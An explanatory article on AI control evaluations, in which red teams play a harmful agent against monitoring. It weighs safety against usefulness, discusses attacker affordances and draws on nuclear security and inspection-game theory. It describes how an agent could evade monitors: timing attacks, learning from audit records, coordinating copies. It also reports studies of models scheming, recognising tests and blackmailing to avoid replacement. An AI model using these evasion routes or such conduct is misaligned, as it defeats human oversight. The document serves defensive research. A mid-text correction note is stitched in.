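# Testing AI monitoring with red-team and blue-team games, and weighing safety against usefulness

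## What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation tests the monitoring around an AI model by estimating how often the model would cause harm unnoticed if it were trying to. One team plays the harmful model and another runs the monitoring, and the result compares a measure of safety with a measure of how much useful work still gets done. The method came out of research in 2023 on AI control, the study of how to get work out of a model safely when nobody can be sure of its aims. Alignment is the separate effort to train models to act as their developers intend. Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a report from a conference on control, notes that developers both train their models to follow users' intent and watch them for suspicious behaviour.

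A control evaluation is meant for a company that runs a capable model as an agent, meaning that the model carries out whole tasks by itself, reading files, writing code and running commands. The company would like to trust the model but has no conclusive way to check whether it can. Developers cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges, so they test it in narrower settings and hope that the results carry over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further and states that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm while it is still developing a model.

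The company also has a second, weaker model, which it trusts because a model too weak to plan and hide a serious attack is unlikely to be attempting one. This model does the agent's job badly, but it can serve as the monitor, which reads the agent's work and gives each piece a suspicion score.

In practice, people fall behind when they try to review everything AI writes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many finished code changes per engineer with the help of AI. The company reached that target after ten months. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, automated review covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The study looked at ordinary quality review at one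 firm, where nobody was looking for sabotage, and the rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat. There is weaker evidence of the same problem in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically lower for AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

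The audit budget is the share of work that people can review. It is nearly always small, and the monitor's scores determine which work they review. For example, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams.

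### Inclination and ability

Whether a model is inclined to do harm is a separate question from whether it could do harm unnoticed if it tried, though people who worry about AI systems often confuse the two. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) calls the first propensity and the second capability. One model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the commands that would work, while another might do it competently but only when told to. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers draws a similar distinction. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

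The two combine by multiplication. For any one task,

P(unnoticed harm) = P(the model attacks) × P(the attack succeeds uncaught, given that the model attacks).

Inclination is the first factor on the right. A control evaluation estimates the second and makes no attempt at the first.

Researchers do try to measure inclination directly, by giving a model the opportunity to do harm without telling it to and watching what it does. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, did this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested four leading models as coding assistants within an AI lab and found no confirmed instance of a model sabotaging safety research. This is only partly reassuring, because the result is equally consistent with models that had no inclination to sabotage and models that recognised the test and behaved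 accordingly.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., October 2026) reported that Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders less often than its Mythos 5 model in simulated hacking exercises. The newer models also said far more often that they might be in an alignment test, so UK AISI could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better, however. OpenAI found that models that often reason about being tested heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests kept some value for ranking models. But because the size and even the direction of the distortion are uncertain, evaluators can't correct a score simply by lowering it.

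Summerfield and colleagues, also at UK AISI, had earlier criticised much of the research on whether models scheme for relying on anecdote, lacking control conditions and having weak theory. Some of the researchers concerned replied that the criticism applied only to certain studies, which the paper had already acknowledged. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, lead author of an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional user, explained that the researchers had closed off the model's milder options one by one until the harmful one looked best. He maintained that they had never told the model to choose it, since the model could always have accepted being replaced. In the same article, José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, was unimpressed by such results and wanted to know how likely the behaviour is, and under what conditions. It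 is hard to say what a test like Lynch's measures, because the researchers apply too much pressure for the result to be a natural rate of misbehaviour but don't ask for the behaviour outright.

In a control evaluation, the testers instruct the model to attack, which reduces or removes several of the difficulties above.

Because the model is told to attack, testers don't have to prove intent from a transcript. They can also collect several hundred attacks in a short test. If a model attacked on its own only once in 100,000 tasks, testers who waited for it to do so would need an enormous number of tasks to see a handful of attacks. The model also isn't being asked for good behaviour, which it could fake. It can still refuse, or attack less skilfully than it could, and either would make the monitoring look better than it is.

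Instructed attacks are useful mainly because the testers know about every one, so they can count how many the monitor misses. Records from real use can't provide a full count. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. That comparison is a sensible check, but it leaves out any attack that both the monitor and the employees missed.

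Something similar already happens in industry. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. OpenAI does this to learn whether the containment holds against models of that ability, so it doesn't matter whether the models would have tried without being told to.

A control evaluation measures how often attacks would get past the monitoring if the model attempted them, not how likely the model is to attempt them. If 12% of attacks get through, a company with a harmless model would get the same figure as a company with a treacherous one of equal skill. This limitation is acceptable, and even convenient, when the model's aims are uncertain, because monitoring that is good enough for a model that attacks whenever it sees a chance is also good enough for one that seldom attacks. This assumes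 that the instructed attacks are about as good as any the model would make on its own.

### Teams, referee and runs

The format comes from computer security, where organisations have long hired people to attack their systems. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines the *blue team* as the group that defends an organisation's information systems against mock attackers, the red team, under rules that a neutral group monitors. The neutral group, which NIST calls the *White Team*, helps to set the rules and metrics beforehand. It then enforces the rules, settles problems, scores the teams and makes sure that the exercise does not disrupt the defender's real work.

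A control evaluation keeps these roles but changes who fills them. The red team, made up of people or programs, plays a model trying to cause harm unnoticed. Usually people write the attack instructions and the capable model carries them out. The blue team designs and runs the monitoring being tested. The attacker is an insider. It doesn't need to break in, because the company has given it files, tools and a job, but it has to make the harm look like part of that job. The rules set how much the red team may know about the monitoring, and this can change the result a good deal.

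A referee outside both teams has to decide whether each attack achieved its harm, using a standard fixed in advance. Otherwise the red team will count near misses as successes and the blue team will count them as failures. In many tests, a program does the scoring. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* presents a software library for such experiments. Each simulated workplace in the library comes with ways to score both the legitimate work and the attacks. In one of them, the model is assigned to update a cloud system's configuration, and the harm is weakening the system's security while doing so.

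The choice of assigned task determines whether a control evaluation measures anything of interest. UK AISI asks for tasks that leading models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse. If a weaker model did the tasks just as well, the company could give it all the work and would not need monitoring.

Each test consists of many runs. In honest runs the model only does its assigned task, and in attack runs it also attempts a specified harm. The monitor scores each run without a label showing which kind it is. The blue team picks a threshold, and the monitor flags every run that scores above it.

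A control evaluation measures a monitor's false alarm rate, which is the share of honest runs it flags, and its detection rate, which is the share of attack runs it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a monitor could detect every attack by flagging every run, which would overwhelm the reviewers, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. Lowering the threshold for flagging a run tends to raise both rates and never lowers either, so a claim that a monitor "catches 70% of attacks" is incomplete without its false alarm rate.

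A party game at the conference that Transformer covered worked on this principle. Players earned points for completing secret side tasks and for correctly reporting other players' suspicious behaviour, and lost points for false reports. Without that penalty, the obvious strategy would have been to report everyone. The reporter dropped below zero on the leaderboard after one wrong accusation.

Real systems are more elaborate than one monitor with one threshold. OpenAI's, as 

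[Correction: delete the unfinished paragraph directly above, which contains a faulty source marker. It reads in full as follows.]

Real systems are more elaborate than one monitor with one threshold. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes four layers at OpenAI, beginning with a lightweight screen that accepts some false alarms so that it misses little. OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of what passes the screen, to get some idea of what the screen overlooks. The two rates apply to a stack like this just as they do to a single monitor.

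### A running example and three outcomes

In a hypothetical case, a company's agent does 100,000 tasks a year and solves 80% of them. A weaker, trusted model would solve 50%. The monitor scores each piece of work before anyone uses it. When it flags one, a person reviews the work and the weaker model redoes the task.

The blue team sets the threshold so that the false alarm rate is 2%. If the agent is honest all year, the monitor flags 2,000 tasks, about eight per working day, which the company's audit budget just covers. In the attack runs, the monitor flags 70% of attacks at this threshold. Of the attacks it misses, 40% succeed. The rest fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as a mistake in the agent's harmful code.

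Every attack then ends in one of three ways:

- Caught: the monitor flags it. The probability is 0.70.
- Succeeded uncaught: the monitor misses it and the harm occurs. The probability is 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.
- Failed uncaught: the monitor misses it and the harm does not occur. The probability is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18.

Recording only whether harm occurred would group the 0.18 of attacks that fail uncaught with the 0.70 that are caught, although these results are very different. After catching an attack, the company has evidence against its agent and can withdraw it. After an uncaught failure, the company doesn't know about the attack, and the agent remains at work and can try again. Monitoring also plays no part in making these uncaught attacks fail. If a more skilful red team made every unflagged attack work, with the detection rate unchanged, the share of attacks that succeed uncaught would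 rise from 0.12 to 0.30.

The example counts every flagged attack as caught, which assumes two things. The first is that the monitor reads the work before the agent acts. If it read the work afterwards, it could flag an attack when the harm was already done, and the referee would need a fourth outcome for attacks discovered too late. The second is that the reviewer recognises the attack. Because the weaker model redoes every flagged task, the harmful version never goes into use, even if the reviewer sees nothing wrong with it. But the company only learns that its agent attacked if the reviewer recognises the attack, and the hurried approvals that He and colleagues observed are a reason not to assume this will happen.

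A detection rate of 70% means that the monitor flags 70% of attacks. The share of flagged work that is malicious can be much lower. If the agent attacks once in a year, reviewers will open about 2,000 honest pieces of work that year and have a 70% chance of opening the malicious one.

### Safety and usefulness

Safety is the probability that no attack succeeds uncaught under stated rules. In the example, safety against a single attack is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and it falls if the agent can attack repeatedly. The definition includes the rules because the 0.88 holds for this red team, with its particular knowledge and permitted actions, against this monitor at this threshold.

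Usefulness is how much of the assigned work gets done with the monitoring in place. Testers measure it on honest runs. Of the 100,000 tasks, 98,000 pass unflagged, and the agent solves 80% of them, or 78,400. The weaker model redoes the other 2,000 and solves half, which adds 1,000. The total is 79,400, or 79.4%, assuming the monitor is no more likely to flag solved tasks than unsolved ones. If it tended to flag the agent's most ambitious work, usefulness would be lower.

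At one extreme, with no monitoring, 40% of attacks work, so safety against a single attack is 0.60. At the other extreme, the weaker model does everything, and no attack occurs if the trust in it is justified.

| Arrangement | Safety against one attack | Usefulness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent without monitoring | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| Agent with the monitor at a 2% false alarm rate | 0.88 | 79.4% |
| Weaker model does every task | 1.00 | 50.0% |

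The monitor raises safety by 0.28 and reduces the number of tasks solved by 600 a year. Giving all the work to the weaker model would remove the remaining 0.12 of risk, but would reduce the number solved by another 29,400 a year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. A company might accept a 12% chance that a botched report slips through but refuse the same chance of losing its customers' records. The usefulness figure also leaves out the reviewers' wages and any delay while flagged work awaits review, so a company comparing real arrangements would have to account for both.

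## Deciding what the red team may know and do

In the running example, attackers who had studied the monitor for a month would probably get more past it than attackers who had never heard of it. So before the first run, the referee lists what the red team may know and do. Each item is called an affordance. The rules also set the agent's files and tools, the number of attempts, and how much the blue team may change the monitoring once the test has started.

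Some of these items are facts the company can look up. If the agent will have no internet connection at work, the red team's model doesn't get one in the test. Other items depend on what a capable model might learn or do by itself, and the company may have little evidence about those. The agent might know which model monitors it, or might be able to tell that nobody has opened its last fifty pieces of work. When in doubt, the people who write the rules usually assume that the attacker has the knowledge or ability in question.

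They do so because an extra affordance can't hurt an attacker who plays well and can always ignore it. Hold the monitoring fixed, and let S(A) be the safety when the red team has the set of affordances A and plays its best response, meaning the strategy that does best against that monitoring. Then for any further affordance a,

S(A with a added) ≤ S(A).

Assuming ideal play, the safety estimate will be too high or unchanged if the test withholds something the real agent would have, and too low or unchanged if it grants something the agent would lack. A company that overestimates its safety may learn of the mistake only through a successful attack, and perhaps not even then. A company that underestimates it spends money and effort on extra reviewers or a lower threshold, but can see that it is doing so and scale back. Evaluators have to check separately whether a real team uses what the rules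 allow.

### Where the habit comes from

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that a cipher system must remain secure even if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, which is short, should need to be secret. Armies lose equipment and their clerks defect, and an army can replace a key overnight but not a whole cipher system.

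In monitoring, the choice of monitor, its instructions and its threshold correspond to the cipher system, and the random draw that decides which unflagged work people review corresponds to the key. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a red team attacking a system like OpenAI's, with its random 5% review, would know the review rate but not which pieces of work are selected.

Machine learning researchers came to this view after many of their defences against adversarial examples failed. These examples are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to make a model err, and other researchers broke the defences by designing attacks for each one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and colleagues asked anyone proposing a defence to state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which together make up a threat model. They also asked for tests against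 attackers who know how the defence works and adapt to it. They allowed a defender to keep a secret only if it was easy to replace and attackers could not extract it by querying the system.

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have planned for an informed attacker since August 2007. The airport has eight terminals and more approach roads than the police have checkpoints. Tambe and An (2011), in *Game Theory for Security*, described the program that schedules the checkpoints and dog patrols. It models the problem as a game in which the police commit to a policy first, and the attacker observes it and then picks a target. Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, justified that order by noting that patrols are visible, so criminals can eventually estimate their chance of meeting police in a given place. Because criminals could exploit a fixed schedule,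 the program draws each schedule at random, with probabilities that account for the value of the targets and the attacker's likely response. As in Kerckhoffs's division, the attacker in the model knows the probabilities but not the day's draw.

The assumption that the attacker knows the policy is deliberately generous. Tambe and An acknowledged that existing work took this knowledge, or something close to it, as given and did not formally model how attackers weigh the effort of surveillance. A would-be attacker at an airport has to spend days near the checkpoints, but an AI agent that handles thousands of tasks for one company may observe how it is monitored in the course of its work, provided it remembers anything between tasks.

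### Five affordances

A company will find it hard to justify withholding the monitoring design from the red team, because the real agent could learn it in several ways. The agent may have read about the system in its training data, find the monitor's instructions in a file, or look them up online. Companies publish a good deal about their monitoring, as OpenAI has. If the red team does not know the design but the real agent does, the test attacks will be cruder than the real ones, and the safety estimate will be too high. To justify withholding the design, a company would need to show that the training data contained no description of it and that the agent cannot read one anywhere else. It should also press the agent to describe its monitoring and confirm that it can only guess. Even then, a capable model could guess that a weaker model reads and scores its work, since that is the obvious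 arrangement, so the company can claim only that the agent does not know the details.

The record of past audits shows which work people reviewed and what they concluded. An attacker who can read it learns what reviewers tend to let through, so a test that hides it from the red team will overstate safety if the real agent can see it. Game theory can quantify how much an attacker gains from watching inspections. The record can also leak indirectly. In the running example, the weaker model redoes every flagged task, so if the agent later opens the same files and finds someone else's solution, it can infer that the monitor flagged its own. Withholding the record from the red team is reasonable if the agent keeps no memory between tasks, cannot reach the audit records, and is never trained on them. The company can test for leaks by giving the agent everything it would see at work and asking it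 to name the tasks that reviewers opened. If the agent does no better than chance, that supports withholding the record.

In the simplest test, the referee picks tasks at random for the attack runs. But a real agent could do honest work for months and attack once, on the task where the harm is easiest to hide. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 90% of attacks on half of the tasks and 50% on the other half. The average is still 70%, and a test with random timing still gives a safety of 0.88. But an agent that attacks only on the weaker half succeeds uncaught with probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, so safety is 0.80. A company could reasonably stop the red team from choosing when to attack if detection hardly varied between tasks, if the agent could not tell which tasks the monitor was weaker on, or if the agent would only ever do a single task. Otherwise the restriction is hard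 to justify, because waiting takes no special access and very little skill.

Practice means trying attacks on a copy of the monitor, seeing the scores and revising. The company often has a better case for withholding practice, since a deployed agent normally gets no score back. It would still have to show that the agent cannot query the monitor or one closely related to it, receives no sign when the monitor flags something, and cannot train on its own attempts. This is harder to show if anyone can download the monitor. If the agent could in fact rehearse, a test without practice overstates safety.

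Human red-teamers may need trial and error to find a plan that a strong model would find immediately, so it can make sense to allow them some practice even when the real agent would get none. They should practice on different tasks from the ones the referee scores, or the result will partly reflect their familiarity with the test.

Companies usually run many copies of an agent at once. Copies that coordinate could divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless to a monitor scoring one piece of work at a time. A test with a single attacker misses this, so its safety estimate is too high if the real copies can cooperate. Cutting the channels between copies is necessary but not sufficient, because identical models with similar information may choose the same plan without communicating. The company would have better evidence that copies can't coordinate if it isolated several, told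 them to make matching choices, and found that they matched no more often than chance. It would also have to look for indirect channels, such as shared files where one copy could leave a note for another.

### The attackers a nuclear plant must withstand

American nuclear regulations cover most of these questions. The design basis threat, part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rules since 1979, describes the attackers that a plant must be able to defend against. In the public version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, the attackers have military training, are willing to die, and know enough to identify the equipment they need to destroy. A knowledgeable insider may help them, perhaps only by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fighting. The attackers carry automatic weapons and explosives, can create diversions, and can attack as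 one group or as several through different entrances. They may also use vehicle bombs, by land or water, alongside the assault. The rule also lists an internal threat and a cyber attack.

So the plant's attackers know the defences and can coordinate by default. The NRC added attacks by several teams from several entry points only when it revised the threat in 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. The NRC described the threat as the attackers against which private guards should reasonably have to defend, so its limits reflect a judgement about guards as much as about attackers. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, Edwin Lyman (2026) pointed out that the agency has never required plants to defend against attack by jets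 or drones.

The NRC tests the guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks the plant with simulated weapons. The exercises began in 1991, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and plants once faced them only every eight years. A 2005 law requires them at least every three years. It also requires the exercises to simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable and requires the NRC to limit conflicts of interest.

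The NRC described the procedure in a February 2026 background paper. Inspectors spend a first week at the plant, touring it, studying its written defensive strategy and running tabletop drills. They use what they learn to write attack scenarios, which the mock attackers work out in detail. The attackers then rehearse for two weeks, during which the plant can object that a scenario is unrealistic, lacks detail or goes beyond the design basis threat. The mock attack takes place during the second week on site. A separate shift of guards fights it while the normal shift continues to protect the plant.

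The mock attackers thus learn the design through inspectors who have studied it, and they get to practice. Their choice of timing is limited, since the plant's staff know which week they are coming. A real attacker would not give that warning, so the exercise probably makes the guards look somewhat better than they are.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the latest published results, which are for 2025. The agency inspected 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility, and planned two exercises for each inspection. Three exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. Of the 33 that went ahead, the NRC rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the guards prevent the loss of a complete set of vital equipment, but only after the attackers have reached part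 of it. The NRC rated no exercise "indeterminate", which would mean that an anomaly had spoiled it. No year from 2018 to 2025 had more than two ineffective exercises.

Results from the 1990s were far worse. By 1998, according to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 had failed to stop the mock attackers from reaching their goal, even though the owners had strengthened security in advance. Lyman accepts that security has improved since then. But the two sets of figures come from programmes with different rules, and the 1990s figures count plants rather than exercises, so dividing one failure rate by the other would not measure the improvement.

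The rules are changing again. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners decided on April 2 to keep a recent reduction from two NRC-led exercises per inspection to one, alongside an inspection of an exercise that the plant runs itself. NRC staff had asked for two because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. The commissioners also gave plants a larger part in writing the scenarios. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC is to stop running exercises and observe one that each plant conducts. The NRC issued a new inspection procedure in June.

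Lyman objects that a plant running its own test has too many chances to bias it in favour of the guards. The tests were never wholly independent, because industry bodies and plant owners already manage the two teams of mock attackers, with NRC inspectors and military advisers supervising. An AI company that writes the rules for testing its own monitoring has the same conflict of interest, and no law requires it to let an outsider choose the attacks.

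### The price of too much caution

Settling every doubt in the attacker's favour can produce an implausible attacker. Suppose a company thinks each of the five affordances has a 20% chance of being available to its agent. If the five were independent, the chance that the agent had all of them would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so a test that grants all five would measure safety in a situation the company considers almost impossible. They are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that can work out the monitoring design is also more likely to be able to coordinate with its copies, so the chance of facing all five together could be much higher than 1 in 3,000. The company has to judge whether the combination is plausible, which is harder than judging each affordance separately.

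Suppose also that a red team with all five affordances gets every attack past the monitor in the running example. Safety then falls to 0.60, the same as with no monitoring. A company that assumed this result applied to its own agent might give all the work to the weaker model and lose 29,400 solved tasks a year, even though the monitor may be adequate against that agent. The company also couldn't tell from the 0.60 figure which assumption caused the drop. If the cause was coordination between copies, running fewer copies or separating them better might be enough. If it was practice against the monitor, the company could work on preventing the agent from accessing the monitor.

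Nuclear regulators have faced the same difficulty. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff planned to adopt a scoring method that caps how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario may combine, so that attacks would be hard but still reasonable for private guards to face. They also planned to stop staging some tactics, such as entry through narrow unattended openings, because the simulations were unrealistic and had led to disputed or indeterminate outcomes. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, cites an earlier decision by the commissioners that security regulation should not aim at zero risk. The proposed rule would require plants to provide "reasonable assurance" instead of "high assurance" while keeping the design basis threat.

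An obvious weakness of the cap, which the NRC staff partly admitted, is that people may conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat. The nuclear industry is also drafting the scoring method, although the staff will evaluate it before using it. Someone who wants a plant to pass can find a sensible reason to leave out almost any single feature, and leaving out enough of them makes the test easy.

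Still, some limit on the attacker is unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues insisted on informed attackers but also wanted reasonable constraints on them, because no defence holds against an attacker who can do anything. The designers of the US Coast Guard's patrol program in Boston, which Tambe and An also described, stopped assuming that attackers always choose perfectly but kept assuming that attackers watch the patrols first.

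Reporting results under several sets of rules is a good way to address the problem of stacked worst cases. The referee can start with every affordance granted and then withhold them one at a time, which takes six sets of rules. Starting with none and granting them one at a time takes six more. Both directions are useful because affordances interact. Knowing the monitor's design may help a team little if it can't practise against the monitor, in which case granting only that knowledge would make it look harmless. Testing all 32 combinations would be more thorough, but few companies would pay for it.

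In the earlier example of timing, the report would give a safety of 0.88 when the referee picks the task and 0.80 when the red team does. A reader with good evidence that the agent can't choose when to attack could use 0.88, and everyone else should use 0.80. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting one, but it takes more work because every set of rules needs its own attack runs. A team also can't forget what it learned under generous rules, so the referee must either use fresh teams or start with the most restrictive rules and loosen them. A company with a dozen results will be tempted to advertise the best one, so the referee should decide before the test which set of rules supplies the headline figure.

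The table shows what happens when a test wrongly withholds each affordance. Wrongly granting one biases the estimate in the other direction.

| Affordance | Bias in the safety estimate if wrongly withheld | What would justify withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the monitoring design | Too high: the attacks don't fit the monitor | No description in the training data or within the agent's reach; under pressure, the agent can only guess |
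| Seeing past audits | Too high: the attackers can't learn what reviewers let through | No memory between tasks, no access to the records and no training on them; the agent can't tell which work people reviewed |
| Choosing the moment | Too high: the test averages over easy and hard moments | Detection hardly varies between tasks, the agent can't tell the easy ones apart, or it does only one task |
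| Practising beforehand | Too high: the attackers can't correct their mistakes | The agent can't query the monitor or a similar model, sees no scores or flags, and can't train on its attempts |
| Coordinating between copies | Too high: the test misses harms divided among several pieces of work | No direct or indirect channels, and isolated copies match their choices no more often than chance |

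## Modelling the test as a game

Even under fixed rules, the number of attacks that get through depends on both teams' strategies. A red team that expects the blue team to check database work closely will hide its attack elsewhere, and a blue team that expects this will look elsewhere too. Game theory can determine the outcome when both teams play as well as the rules allow.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so one number, the payoff, describes each outcome for both players. In a control evaluation, the payoff can be the probability of catching an attack, which the blue team tries to raise and the red team tries to lower.

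Suppose a company has one piece of work of type A and one of type B, can audit only one, and knows that its agent may have hidden an attack in either. If reviewers audit the piece that contains the attack, they recognise the attack with probability 0.9 for type A and 0.6 for type B, which is harder to read. The table gives the probability of detection for each pair of choices.

| | Attack in A | Attack in B |
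|---|---:|---:|
| Audit A | 0.9 | 0 |
| Audit B | 0 | 0.6 |

If the company always audits A, an attacker who knows this uses B and always escapes. Always auditing B fails in the same way, so any fixed choice guarantees a detection probability of 0. The company does better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. If it audits A with probability p, it catches an attack in A with probability 0.9p and an attack in B with probability 0.6(1 − p). The attacker will go wherever detection is lower, so the company should make the two equal:

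0.9p = 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.4.

The probability of detection is then 0.36 whichever type the attacker picks. The company spends 60% of its audits on the type its reviewers are worse at, because the attacker would otherwise choose that type. Using a fair coin to decide which type to audit would guarantee a probability of only 0.30.

The attacker can do the same calculation. By attacking A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, it keeps detection down to 0.36 whatever the company audits. Since each side can hold the other to 0.36, that number is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value. This is the minimax theorem. If M(x, y) is the expected payoff when the blue team plays the mixed strategy x and the red team plays y, then

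max over x of [min over y of M(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of M(x, y)].

On the left, the blue team sets its probabilities first and the red team responds; on the right, the red team goes first. By the theorem, the order doesn't matter, provided the player who moves second learns the other's probabilities but not the result of the random draw.

Without randomisation, the result depends heavily on who moves first. If the company has to commit to its audit first, it catches the attack with probability 0. If the attacker moves first and the company can see where the attack is, the attacker chooses B and the company catches it with probability 0.6. Testers can accidentally report a figure like the 0.6 if the blue team adjusts its monitor after studying the test attacks and then measures detection on those same attacks. The blue team has then moved second in the test, but it will move first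 in deployment.

### Inspection games

The study of how to spread a few inspections over many opportunities began with arms control. In 1962 Melvin Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, analysed an inspector checking a country that might break a treaty, and Michael Maschler extended the work in 1966. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis retell the problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The game lasts n periods, and the inspector can inspect in m of them. The smuggler sees each inspection as it happens and may act at most once.

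Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a general version. Let the inspector gain 1 for catching a violation and lose 1 for missing one, with 0 for both sides if the violator never acts. For a single intended violation, the value to the inspector is

v = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. With 10 periods and 2 inspections, the top line is C(9, 2) = 36 and the bottom line is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, so the value is −36/56, or about −0.643.

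If the violator can't see the inspections, the inspector picks 2 of the 10 periods at random. The violator then faces a 20% chance of detection in any period, and the value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.600. Letting the violator watch lowers the inspector's expected payoff by 0.043, on a scale where a successful violation counts as −1.

A game with two periods and one inspection shows why the inspector does worse when the violator can watch. If the violator can't watch, the inspector tosses a coin to choose the period, and the value of the game to the inspector is 0. A violator who can watch can wait through the first period. If the inspector uses the inspection then, the violator can safely act in the second period. If not, the violator knows that the inspection is still to come and stays honest. The inspector therefore has to save the inspection for the second period more often, and does best by using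 it in the first with probability 1/3. The violator then gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average by acting at once, and also 1/3 by waiting, so the value drops from 0 to −1/3.

Watching the inspections helps the violator only because the violator is free to stay honest. If the violator has to act in some period, Ferguson and Melolidakis point out, the players can ignore what they learn during the game, and the value is the same as if both had chosen their periods in advance. In the ten-period game, that value is −0.600 whether or not the violator sees the inspections. Watching also gives no advantage when being caught is no worse for the violator than doing nothing. In that case, according to von Stengel, the inspector chooses every set of m periods with equal probability, and a violation gets through with probability 0.8 whether or not the violator watches.

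In a control evaluation, a red team that scores a point for each success and loses nothing for a failed attack would therefore gain no advantage from the audit record in these models. The referee might conclude that the record is harmless, even though an agent that would rather wait than risk detection could use it. Real audit records also show which kinds of work reviewers find hard, which the models leave out because all their periods are alike.

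In the ten-period game, the inspector inspects the first period with probability 10/56, or about 0.18. Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best probabilities stay the same however many violations the other side intends, but only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what the violator would have gained from it. An inspector who missed a violation can then follow the same schedule without knowing how many are left. The value of the game does change, falling to −64/56 with two intended violations.

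In some settings the harm grows until someone notices it. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, considered a polluter and an inspector who can make one secret check before a thorough inspection at the end of the period. If the secret check never errs, the best random timing limits the expected time that pollution goes undetected to 1/e of the period, or about 37%. A check on a known date can do no better than 50%, since the polluter either starts at the beginning or waits until just after the check. A company whose monitor reads work after the agent has acted faces a similar problem.

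### Fixing the false alarm rate

Unlike most of these inspectors, a monitor sometimes accuses an honest party, and these false alarms make it harder to treat the contest as zero-sum. In its summary, *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a book chapter on treaty verification, calls the zero-sum model questionable because both sides want to avoid false alarms and because the inspected party might prefer to behave legally.

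Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, dealt with this by splitting the game in two. Their subject was nuclear material. Inspectors compare how much material a plant should contain with how much they measure, and measurement errors mean that the figures seldom match exactly. An operator can hide a theft among those errors. In the full game both sides lose from a false alarm, and the operator may choose not to steal. But once the operator has decided to steal and the inspector has capped the false alarm rate at some level α, the only matter left in dispute is whether the inspector detects the theft. The operator's plan can't change the false alarm rate, because false alarms happen only when there is no theft. What remains is a zero-sum game with the value

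v(α) = max over tests with a false alarm rate of at most α of [min over violation plans of the detection probability].

The other, non-zero-sum part of the problem determines the false alarm rate and how often the operator steals. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) reached the same criterion for an inspector who announces the test in advance: the inspector should fix the false alarm rate and minimise the largest probability of missing a violation. They assumed that it doesn't matter how early a violation is detected.

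Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe inspection as extending statistical hypothesis testing to cases where someone can manipulate the data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the basic result in hypothesis testing, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, in 1933. It applies when the tester knows how the evidence is distributed in honest cases and in guilty ones. For each possible piece of evidence, the tester divides its probability in guilty cases by its probability in honest ones, then flags the highest ratios first until the test reaches the permitted false alarm rate. No test with the same or a lower false alarm rate has a higher detection rate.

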